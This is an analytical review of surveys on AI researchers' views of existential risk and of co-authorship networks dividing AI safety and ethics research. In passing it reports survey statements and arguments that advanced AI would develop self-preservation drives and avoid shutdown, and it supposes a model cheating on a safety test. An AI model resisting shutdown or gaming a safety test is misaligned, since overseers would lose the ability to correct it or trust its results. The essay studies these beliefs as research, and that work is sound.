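| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
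| Empirical risk minimization (machine learning) | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | A way to represent which variables depend directly on which others | 41% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. This low familiarity is also less striking when compared with the last two rows, where more than 40% of these experts barely knew two standard ideas from their own field.

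People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least one respondent in seven therefore accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop self-preservation drives and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives each profession's average agreement with five statements,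 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
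| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. The safety researchers differed from both groups most on the off switch and least on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. This counts somewhat against the idea that unfamiliarity explains the disagreement, because the statement about self-preservation is the closest to instrumental convergence, a term that 70% of the academics barely knew.

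### A weak link that may depend on eight people

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Other comparisons look stronger. For example, 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

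But these figures include the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they work in the field. There were very few of them. Field's percentages by profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would make eight of them safety researchers. Even so small a group can produce a correlation across the whole sample. If a share *p* of the sample differs from everyone else by *a* points in familiarity and *b* points in belief, and the standard deviations of the two measures are *s* and *t*, that difference alone produces a correlation of

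*p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b* / (*s* × *t*)

The safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 86 and scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement that risks are overstated, which had a standard deviation of 1.19. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 while everyone else averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1.35 overall. The correlation would be

0.093 × 0.907 × 2.5 × (−1.7) / (1.35 × 1.19) = −0.22

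This nearly matches Field's result, and it assumes that familiarity makes no difference among the other respondents. But the familiarity scores are guesses, so there may still be a real link among those respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether there is.

### People who had thought about it more

ESPAI is a better test because its sample is much larger and contains few safety researchers. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction-level risk was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

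As with the regional medians, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because a small rise in the share of respondents answering 10% or more could produce it.

The people who had thought more about advanced AI were also more hopeful about long-run outcomes. Their median for "extremely good" was 15%, compared with 10% for people who had thought less, while both groups had a median of 5% for "extremely bad". Thinking about advanced AI seems to go with expecting it to matter a great deal, rather than simply fearing it.

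According to a table in the preprint, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of over 10%, which is impossible if their median was 5%. The medians are more consistent with the full sample, in which only 38% gave such outcomes a chance of at least 10%.

### Which came first, the reading or the worry?

Researchers who read the arguments for AI risk, such as instrumental convergence, may find them convincing and start to worry. Programmes that recruit researchers into AI safety largely depend on this.

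Concern about AI could also lead people to learn the arguments. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read the books, attend the talks and learn the vocabulary, while someone who thinks the subject is silly will probably stop reading early. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result.

Alternatively, a third trait, such as a belief that AGI is coming, could make people both well-read and worried. Vael Gates concludes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that this belief is roughly a prerequisite for concern about AI risk. It would also make the literature seem worth reading. A taste for abstract argument could have the same effect. Field cites Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about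 very advanced ones. People who enjoy thought experiments are more likely both to finish an essay on superintelligence and to be convinced by it.

A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it records what people know and what they believe at the same moment. Giving people the arguments and seeing whether they change their minds helps. If the arguments are persuasive, people who hear them should become more worried. If the worry comes first, unworried people should change little. If a third trait is responsible, the arguments should persuade some people and not others.

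Field tried a small version of this. Each respondent rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly chosen passages. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner that describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects.

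Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Some readers also had objections that more reading probably wouldn't remove. One complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same reasoning about computer chips would predict transistors smaller than the shortest length in physics.

### Gates's interviews and what happened afterwards

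Gates's 2022 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, which allowed more time for the arguments than a short passage does. Gates presented the argument about unintended goals and the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

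These are large effects for one conversation, but people weren't asked in the follow-up which way their beliefs had changed. Researchers who had rejected the first argument in the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Some may have found it more convincing later, and others may have become clearer about why they disagreed. None of the 12 people who did something new had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. There was also no comparison group, and people who enjoyed the conversation may want to tell the interviewer that it mattered.

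Gates also asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of those who weren't asked had done so, the share of all interviewees would be about a quarter. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, so their answers were at least consistent.

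Researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept the first argument. By a rough count, 64% of them accepted it, compared with 54% of the others. Of the 55 researchers who accepted the argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. With groups this small, the ten-point gap could well be due to chance, although Gates found a similar weak tendency on several other measures.

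In the grouping based on online profiles, 70% of reinforcement learning researchers accepted the argument, against 43% of vision researchers. The reinforcement learning researchers were also more likely to have heard of alignment, but even if all of them had and none of the vision researchers had, a ten-point effect of having heard of it would explain only 10 of the 27 points between them. The true effect might be larger, since its standard error is also about ten points and having heard of a term is a crude measure of knowing the arguments. Exposure also differs between employers. In the 2025 interviews on automating AI research, laboratory staff discussed AI risk at work far more than academics did.

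The kind of material people read may matter as much as the amount. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The researchers preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers and gave low ratings to two pieces that were more philosophical and are popular among people already concerned about AI. Several wanted more empirical evidence and less speculation.

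But Gates and Burns measured whether people liked a text, agreed with it and found it informative, not whether it changed their minds. Readers of the post pointed out that the favourite, a series by Steinhardt, barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. An essay that leaves out the controversial part is easier to agree with. If researchers mainly dislike the conclusion, a more technical introduction won't do much to persuade them.

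### An evening at Harvard

The clearest evidence that arguments can persuade comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, though few in the audience were academic researchers. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. About 180 people attended, and the audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the before-and-after answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

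The mean estimate of extinction-level risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had known less about the subject changed their answers more.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
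| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, plausibly because the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts is based on only two people and may be due to chance.

But Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and estimates before the event. If earlier books and talks had moved people as much as this event moved the newcomers, the well-informed attendees should have arrived with higher estimates. One explanation is that the audience chose to be there. People who know nothing about AI risk and aren't worried have little reason to attend, whereas an unworried expert might come for the argument. The audience would then be short of unworried newcomers, whose low estimates would have made the link visible.

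Another explanation is that the effect of the talk wears off. The second survey came right after the talk, when people may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. If Kestin and Soares had asked again a few months later, as Gates did, they could have checked whether the newcomers still gave higher estimates.

### Four months of paid argument

The longest test was a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Teams competed for cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability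 of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views. The superforecasters had spent months with people who were paid to persuade them, so their scepticism can hardly be due to unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk. The experts also kept their views after hearing the sceptics' best arguments.

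Individuals' views may still have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. The prizes also had an unavoidable weakness, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it. Machine learning researchers might also respond differently from superforecasters to a technical argument.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people who disagreed even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure to new information and opposing views would have changed people's beliefs more. But the institute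 picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade, which makes the larger tournament better evidence on this point.

Stubbornness of this kind also occurs outside AI. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents in a scientific dispute do research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists from such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. If scientists often keep their theories after running an experiment with their critics, it is not surprising that forecasters kept their views after a debate about the year 2100, and we can infer little from this about which side had the better arguments.

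The results for the newcomers at Harvard and the forecasters in the tournament are consistent if hearing the arguments for the first time changes some people's minds and hearing them again changes hardly anyone's. Persuasion and selection could then reinforce each other. A student who becomes slightly worried after a talk might read more, meet other worried people and perhaps take a job in AI safety, while an equally well-informed student who found the talk weak might never think about it again. Ten years later, the first would know all the terms in Field's survey and the second almost none, because they reacted differently to one talk.

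### Knowing the literature and being right

Sceptics can also reply that, even if familiarity and worry were closely correlated, knowing a literature is no evidence that it is correct. Astrologers, for example, know far more about star signs than astronomers do and are far more likely to believe in them. People who are unconvinced by their early reading on a subject stop there, so those who know it best will tend to believe in it whether or not it is true.

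Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, but climate scientists can point to decades of temperature records, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

People who worry about AI risk are also accused of ignorance. Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public in mind, but researchers gave similar answers in 2016. Grace (2017) sorted the explanations that 74 of them wrote. The main complaint was roughly that AI could handle only narrow, well-specified problems, and nobody knew how to get from there to general intelligence. Grace took this correction seriously, but suspected that the researchers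 had also misread the worried side by assuming that anyone who fears advanced AI must expect it soon.

The tournament has since provided a small test of who understood AI better. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models, the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that occurred, while the superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts, who were more worried about AI, were therefore also less surprised by its progress. This is some evidence that they better understood how fast AI would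 improve, but it doesn't show that they were right about whether it will kill people.

Familiarity still affects how much weight a sceptical answer deserves. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and some of them had presumably never heard why safety researchers doubt this. Gates's interviews are better evidence of informed disagreement, because everyone heard the argument before judging it, and 40 of the 95 who responded never accepted it. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or to catch it in testing before release. Others said that people have conflicting goals too and that society copes. A safety researcher would have answers to all of these objections, but they were objections to the argument itself, and knowing the vocabulary better would not have removed them.

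## Do co-authorship networks divide along the same lines?

People who write about AI safety and people who write about AI ethics mostly co-author papers within their own group. In the main study of the question, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one group. The existing networks don't show whether people who share a view of AI risk also write together, because they record topics and not beliefs.

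### From a list of papers to a network

Each paper adds a tie between every pair of its authors, so a paper by Ana, Ben and Chen adds three ties. If Chen then writes another paper with Dina, Ana is two steps away from Dina, even if they have never met.

Large papers add far more ties than small ones, since *n* authors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A paper with 100 authors adds 4,950 ties, as many as 1,650 papers with three authors each. Some analysts reduce this effect by giving ties from large papers less weight. *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship across 200 well-known safety papers, gives each tie a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). A tie from a paper with 101 authors counts a tenth as much as one from a two-author paper.

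To measure homophily, an analyst also has to label each author, for example by employer, country or research topic. Homophily is then the share of ties between people with the same label.

### Six thousand papers on safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) labelled authors by topic, starting with 102,329 papers published at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues cover machine learning and AI in general, five cover language research, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

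They then searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". In a test on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched around half of the irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the 11,831 matching papers and reject any whose main topic was something else. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with more than 90% of them. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

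Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A paper that matches only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, one that matches only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics, and any paper in between is mixed. Authors get their labels the same way, from all their papers together.

Finally, Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors. Co-authors with only one paper each always share a label, so keeping them would have inflated homophily. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 were safety-only, 1,003 were ethics-only and 2,328 were mixed.

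### How to read 83.1%

A homophily of 83.1% means little unless we know what level to expect by chance. If everyone in a network worked on safety, homophily would be 100% even if researchers chose their co-authors at random.

Suppose that the 2,236 safety-only and ethics-only authors chose their co-authors at random. Safety authors make up 55.1% of them and ethics authors 44.9%. The chance that both ends of a tie are safety authors is 0.551², and the chance that both are ethics authors is 0.449². Together these come to about 50.5%. The excess over chance, on a scale where 0 is random mixing and 1 is complete separation, is

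(0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.66

The division is strong but far from complete. The same result would occur if about two-thirds of co-authorship ties always stayed within a group and the rest formed without regard to topic.

This calculation ignores mixed authors and assumes that authors in both groups have the same number of ties. The published figures can be used to check the second assumption, and they also explain why the overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for either group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers, so the overall figure can't be an average of the two.

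The reason is that a tie between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. For every 100 ties across the divide, the published shares imply about 277 ties between safety researchers and 214 between ethics researchers:

- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Each tie has two ends, and safety researchers account for 654 of the 1,182 ends (55.3%), almost the same as their share of the authors. Calculating the baseline from ends of ties instead of numbers of authors gives 50.6%, and the excess is still 0.66.

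Roytburg and Miller also compared their results with two kinds of randomised network, 1,000 of each. In one, they kept every tie and shuffled the labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but changed which co-authors those ties led to. For example, if A has written with B and C with D, rewiring might join A to D and C to B. Homophily was much higher in the real network than in either kind of randomised network.

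### Labels that come from the ties

These tests rule out chance, but not an effect of the labelling. A co-authored paper helps to determine the label of each person who wrote it, so co-authors will tend to have matching labels even if nobody prefers to work with people who share their label.

For example, suppose two researchers have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each researcher's label is the topic of most of their papers. Their labels will match 62.5% of the time, not 50%. If two of their three papers are joint, the labels will match 75% of the time. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this effect, because it breaks the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels.

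The excess would fall from 0.66 to 0.55 if the true baseline were 62.5%, and to 0.32 if it were 75%, so a division would remain in either case. A fairer measurement would label each member of a pair using only papers that person wrote without the other.

Another problem with the labels is that, by Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can't have written a paper together. A joint paper on safety would have made the ethics author mixed, a joint paper on ethics would have made the safety author mixed, and a mixed paper would have done both. Yet about one tie in six crosses the divide. Roytburg and Miller presumably used a looser rule when they counted ties, perhaps putting mixed authors on the side they lean towards, but the paper doesn't describe one. The code is public, so readers could check which rule was used.

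Whether the count includes mixed authors matters a great deal, because they make up 51% of the network. If it left them out, it would cover only about a quarter of all ties, assuming mixed authors had as many ties as other authors and chose co-authors without regard to label. The statement that over four in five collaborations stay within safety or ethics would then apply only to that quarter.

Authors with more papers were also more likely to be mixed (51% of those with at least two papers, compared with 9% of those with one). Some mixed authors must really work in both fields, but others may have been classed as mixed because of a single word. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so an ethics paper whose abstract mentions the validation of a survey could be classed as mixed. The keywords can also separate people who study the same thing. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and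 "interpretability" a safety one, though both can describe work on why a model gave a particular answer.

### Distances and go-betweens

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate pairs of authors. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
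| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three co-authorship steps, pairs from different groups are the least connected. Within five, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Cross-group pairs are still below the average of the two within-group rates, 19.3%, because safety researchers are so well connected with each other. Within seven steps, the difference from the average is no longer statistically significant. Ethics research therefore looks more like many small clusters, some of them linked to safety research, than one closed group.

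Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-group pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when labels are shuffled. Some of this gap may have little to do with separation. Given the numbers of safety-only and ethics-only authors, the average for all pairs in the five-step row is about 18.6%, which is roughly what shuffling labels among those authors alone should produce. The 21.5% figure suggests that the shuffling also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who are probably better connected because they have written more.

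The study claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, but the matching result in the body of the paper is about authors. The 5% of authors with the most ties lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 1% lie on 58.0%.

Paths are concentrated like this in any network with a few very well-connected people, just as most flights between small airports go through a hub. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the paths between the groups, so the division between the two fields accounts for only 1.7 percentage points of the concentration. The result also doesn't show that these authors work in both fields, since someone can lie on a path between two groups without having published in either. It is better evidence that AI research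 depends on a small number of prolific collaborators than that a few people play a special role in connecting safety and ethics.

### Who is missing from the map?

The 6,442 papers are about 6% of those the twelve venues published, and the network leaves out co-authorships on the rest. A vision researcher with forty papers on object detection and two on fairness counts as an ethics researcher. If she wrote twenty of the forty with a colleague who has also written two papers on red teaming, the network shows no tie between them. The fields may therefore look closer in a network that covers all of machine learning. The specialised vision conferences are also missing, an unfortunate omission because vision researchers were among the more sceptical of Gates's interviewees.

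*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers more of the field. It reports each subfield's clustering coefficient, which is roughly the chance that two of a researcher's co-authors have also written together. Between 2020 and 2024 the coefficient was 0.340 in computer vision, 0.377 in machine learning and 0.399 in language research, the lowest on record for each subfield. This suggests that researchers have increasingly worked outside fixed teams. But these figures describe co-authorship within each subfield, so they don't show how often vision researchers write with language researchers.

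The safety half of Roytburg and Miller's network covers more than work on dangerous future systems, which is what some people mean by AI safety. It includes robustness, for example, which covers such problems as a model that stops recognising road signs in fog. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, matched 4,317 of the network's papers with entries in a newer collection that defines safety more narrowly. Silva's classification agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. It put 31% of the safety papers under reliability and explanation, and 32% under general machine learning with no particular focus on safety.

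This difference in definitions also leaves open whether people who work on misaligned or uncontrollable AI are more or less isolated from ethics researchers than the broad safety group is. Anyone could recount the ties with Silva's labels once the data are public.

### How large is AI safety?

Estimates of the field's size vary for the same reason. The most recent figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by its title and abstract. The share classed as safety research was 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Silva also used language models and a fairly narrow definition, and found almost the same share for 2025, 6.4% of papers at ten venues. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and puts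 the share at about 12%, or more than 2,000 papers.

By Silva's count, safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 onwards, while safety grew from 0.5%.

Separate conferences explain only part of the division between safety and ethics researchers. Silva found that 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language venues, so authors from both fields can meet at the same large conferences.

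The difference in methods between the two fields may be a bigger obstacle. About 38% of the safety papers analyse a model's internal workings, compared with 2% of the ethics papers. Only a tenth of the ethics papers collect data from participants, but that is about nine times the share of safety papers that do. Someone who traces signals through a neural network and someone who interviews benefit claimants would have little reason to write a paper together, even if their views were the same.

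Older counts are useful mainly as history. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, used a very broad definition of AI safety and found about 45,000 articles on it between 2018 and 2023. That was only about 2% of all AI research, because the total includes far more than the leading conferences.

### Companies, universities and funders

Much of the growth in safety research has come from people with no visible connection to the organisations usually associated with it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The paper estimates that its check misses about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the change.

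Frontier laboratories still appear on many of the papers. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, after adjusting for topic, companies' papers on generative AI had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1% to 2% for academic papers.

In the co-authorship network of 200 papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central. The laboratories' researchers wrote mostly with their own colleagues. Even so, more than 95% of the 1,815 authors were linked to one another, directly or through chains of co-authors. Researchers who had listed different affiliations on different papers made up less than a tenth of the authors but a majority of those best placed to connect others.

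That last result is partly automatic. Someone with only one paper can't be a go-between, because their co-authors are all tied to each other, and can't have listed different employers on different papers.

The two social science doctoral students who built the network chose its 200 papers by hand from reading lists and online forums. Readers objected that the sample was small and opinionated, and one pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Universities may also look more central than they are, because such programmes often use mentors from universities and fellows may list the university where they are studying. The sample is best seen as a selection of work that safety researchers consider important, and it covers a much smaller field than the one Roytburg and Miller mapped.

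### Do the two fields refer to each other?

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, so references are a better guide than co-authorship to whether two fields know each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to check 3,555 ethics and safety papers for any reference to the other field. It found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

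They also had the model score how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By their thresholds, 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real extent. Of the other 163, they classed 72 as placing the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 as bringing them together, and 32 as rejecting the other side's approach. Only 1.5% of ethics papers were in the last category, though that was about four times the share of safety papers. The public quarrel over present and future harms hardly appears in the research literature.

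Researchers who don't mention a topic don't necessarily disapprove of work on it. Most papers solve a narrow problem, and a researcher presenting a method for finding features in a neural network has no obvious reason to discuss workplace surveillance. It is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual without a comparison, such as how often language researchers refer to robotics. The sorting also involved a lot of judgement, and agreement was only fair to moderate before the two researchers looked at the model's explanations and revised their own scores.

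The choice of papers probably also made the fields look further apart. Many of the safety papers came from prominent laboratories and individuals. All the ethics papers came from two specialised conferences, so the sample excluded those at the general conferences, which make up most ethics papers by Silva's count.

Papers that bridge safety and ethics are often about human values. About a third of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Safety researchers need a way to make models follow human preferences, which raises the question ethics researchers ask about whose preferences those are. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, although that is a large part of safety research.

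### Topics are not beliefs

A paper's topic is weak evidence of its authors' views, so a map with safety on one side and ethics on the other does not reliably show which researchers are worried about AI risk. In Silva's collection, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The largest topics were interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, and training models to behave as intended. Researchers can work on any of these because customers want reliable products, the problems are interesting, or a supervisor suggested it. Ethics researchers who study hiring software may also think that extinction is a real possibility.

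A strong division by topic could go with almost no division by belief. Suppose that the safety and ethics groups are the same size, that 60% of safety researchers and 40% of ethics researchers are worried about extinction-level risk, and that people choose co-authors by topic alone. Two safety researchers, or two ethics researchers, will agree with each other 52% of the time, and a pair with one of each will agree 48% of the time. If 83.1% of ties are within groups, then

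0.831 × 52% + 0.169 × 48% = 51.3%

of ties will join people who agree about the risk. Random mixing would produce 50%. Even if the groups were 90% and 10% worried, the figure would be only about 71%.

The true shares are unknown, since hardly any survey reports the views of ethics researchers separately. Belief could also divide researchers in ways that a map of topics would miss. Two interpretability researchers have the same label even if one fears superintelligence and the other has no interest in it. If they write a paper together, their tie counts towards the 83.1% just as a tie between two people who both fear it would.

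## Do colleagues influence each other, or do the like-minded find each other?

Co-authors might share views on AI risk because like-minded people choose each other (selection), because colleagues persuade each other (influence), or because something in their surroundings affects them all. So even if a survey found that co-authors agree, that wouldn't show that they had changed each other's minds. Experiments show that scientists influence each other's judgements, at least on small matters and for a short time, but whether they do so on AI risk is unknown.

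### Six researchers and seven ties

Ana, Ben and Chen have all written papers with one another, and so have Dina, Emil and Farah. Chen and Dina have also written a paper together. That makes seven co-author ties, three inside each group and one between them. In a survey, Ana, Ben and Chen say they are worried about extinction-level risk, and the other three say they are not. Six of the seven ties, or 86%, join people who agree.

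Chance alone could produce this. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people are worried. In two of them, all three worried people are in the same group, and six ties join people who agree. In the other 18, each group splits two against one, and only two or three ties join people who agree. So if opinions had nothing to do with co-authorship, a division this sharp would appear 10% of the time, which is too often to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

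In a larger network, chance would be a poor explanation for agreement within groups. With four groups of three people, two groups worried and two not, there are 924 ways to choose the six worried people, and only six of those ways make every group unanimous. But adding groups doesn't show why the members of each group agree.

Perhaps Ana, Ben and Chen were already worried as students, met in a reading group on AI safety, and began to write together. Perhaps only Ana was worried, and she persuaded the other two during two years of joint work. Or all three may work in a laboratory where a model cheated on a safety test, and the test results alone would have been enough to worry each of them. The map would show the same seven ties and the same three worried people in every case. But if Ana changed her mind, Ben and Chen would have a reason to follow her only if she influences them.

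### Why it isn't enough to watch people over time

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might have jumped because Joey inspired him. They might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller-coasters and have the same appetite for thrills. The bridge might also have been collapsing. Someone who sees only the friendship and the jumps usually can't tell which explanation is right.

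Observing the same researchers repeatedly doesn't necessarily show whether colleagues influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if some unrecorded trait affects both whom people work with and what they think, unworried people with worried co-authors could be more likely to become worried a year later even if their co-authors hadn't persuaded them.

A made-up case shows why. Suppose half of all researchers have a taste for philosophical argument, and people write only with others who match them on this. In any year, a researcher with the taste has an 80% chance of being worried, and one without it has a 20% chance, whatever their co-authors think. Nobody influences anybody. Among researchers who were not worried last year, the results would be:

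| Co-author last year | Share worried this year |
|---|---|
| Worried | 50% |
| Not worried | 24% |

If Ana was unworried and Ben was worried, their answers cancel out, and there is an even chance that both have the taste. Ana's chance of being worried this year is therefore 50%, halfway between 20% and 80%. If neither was worried, there is a 94% chance that both lack the taste, and Ana's chance is only 24%. An analyst who didn't know about the taste would conclude that a worried co-author roughly doubles a person's chance of becoming worried. Accounting for Ana's own earlier answer doesn't prevent this mistake, because that answer is an imperfect guide to her taste and Ben's answer gives more information about it.

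The problem goes away if the analyst can measure the parts of the trait that affect people's opinions, or the parts that affect their choice of co-authors. But it is hard to know whether a list of traits is complete. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. The study compared people who were alike on 46 characteristics, but if friends behaved alike because they shared some other characteristic, this could still have been mistaken for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and whose weight changes for the same reason. Researchers who didn't ask about injuries might conclude that one student's weight change caused the other's.

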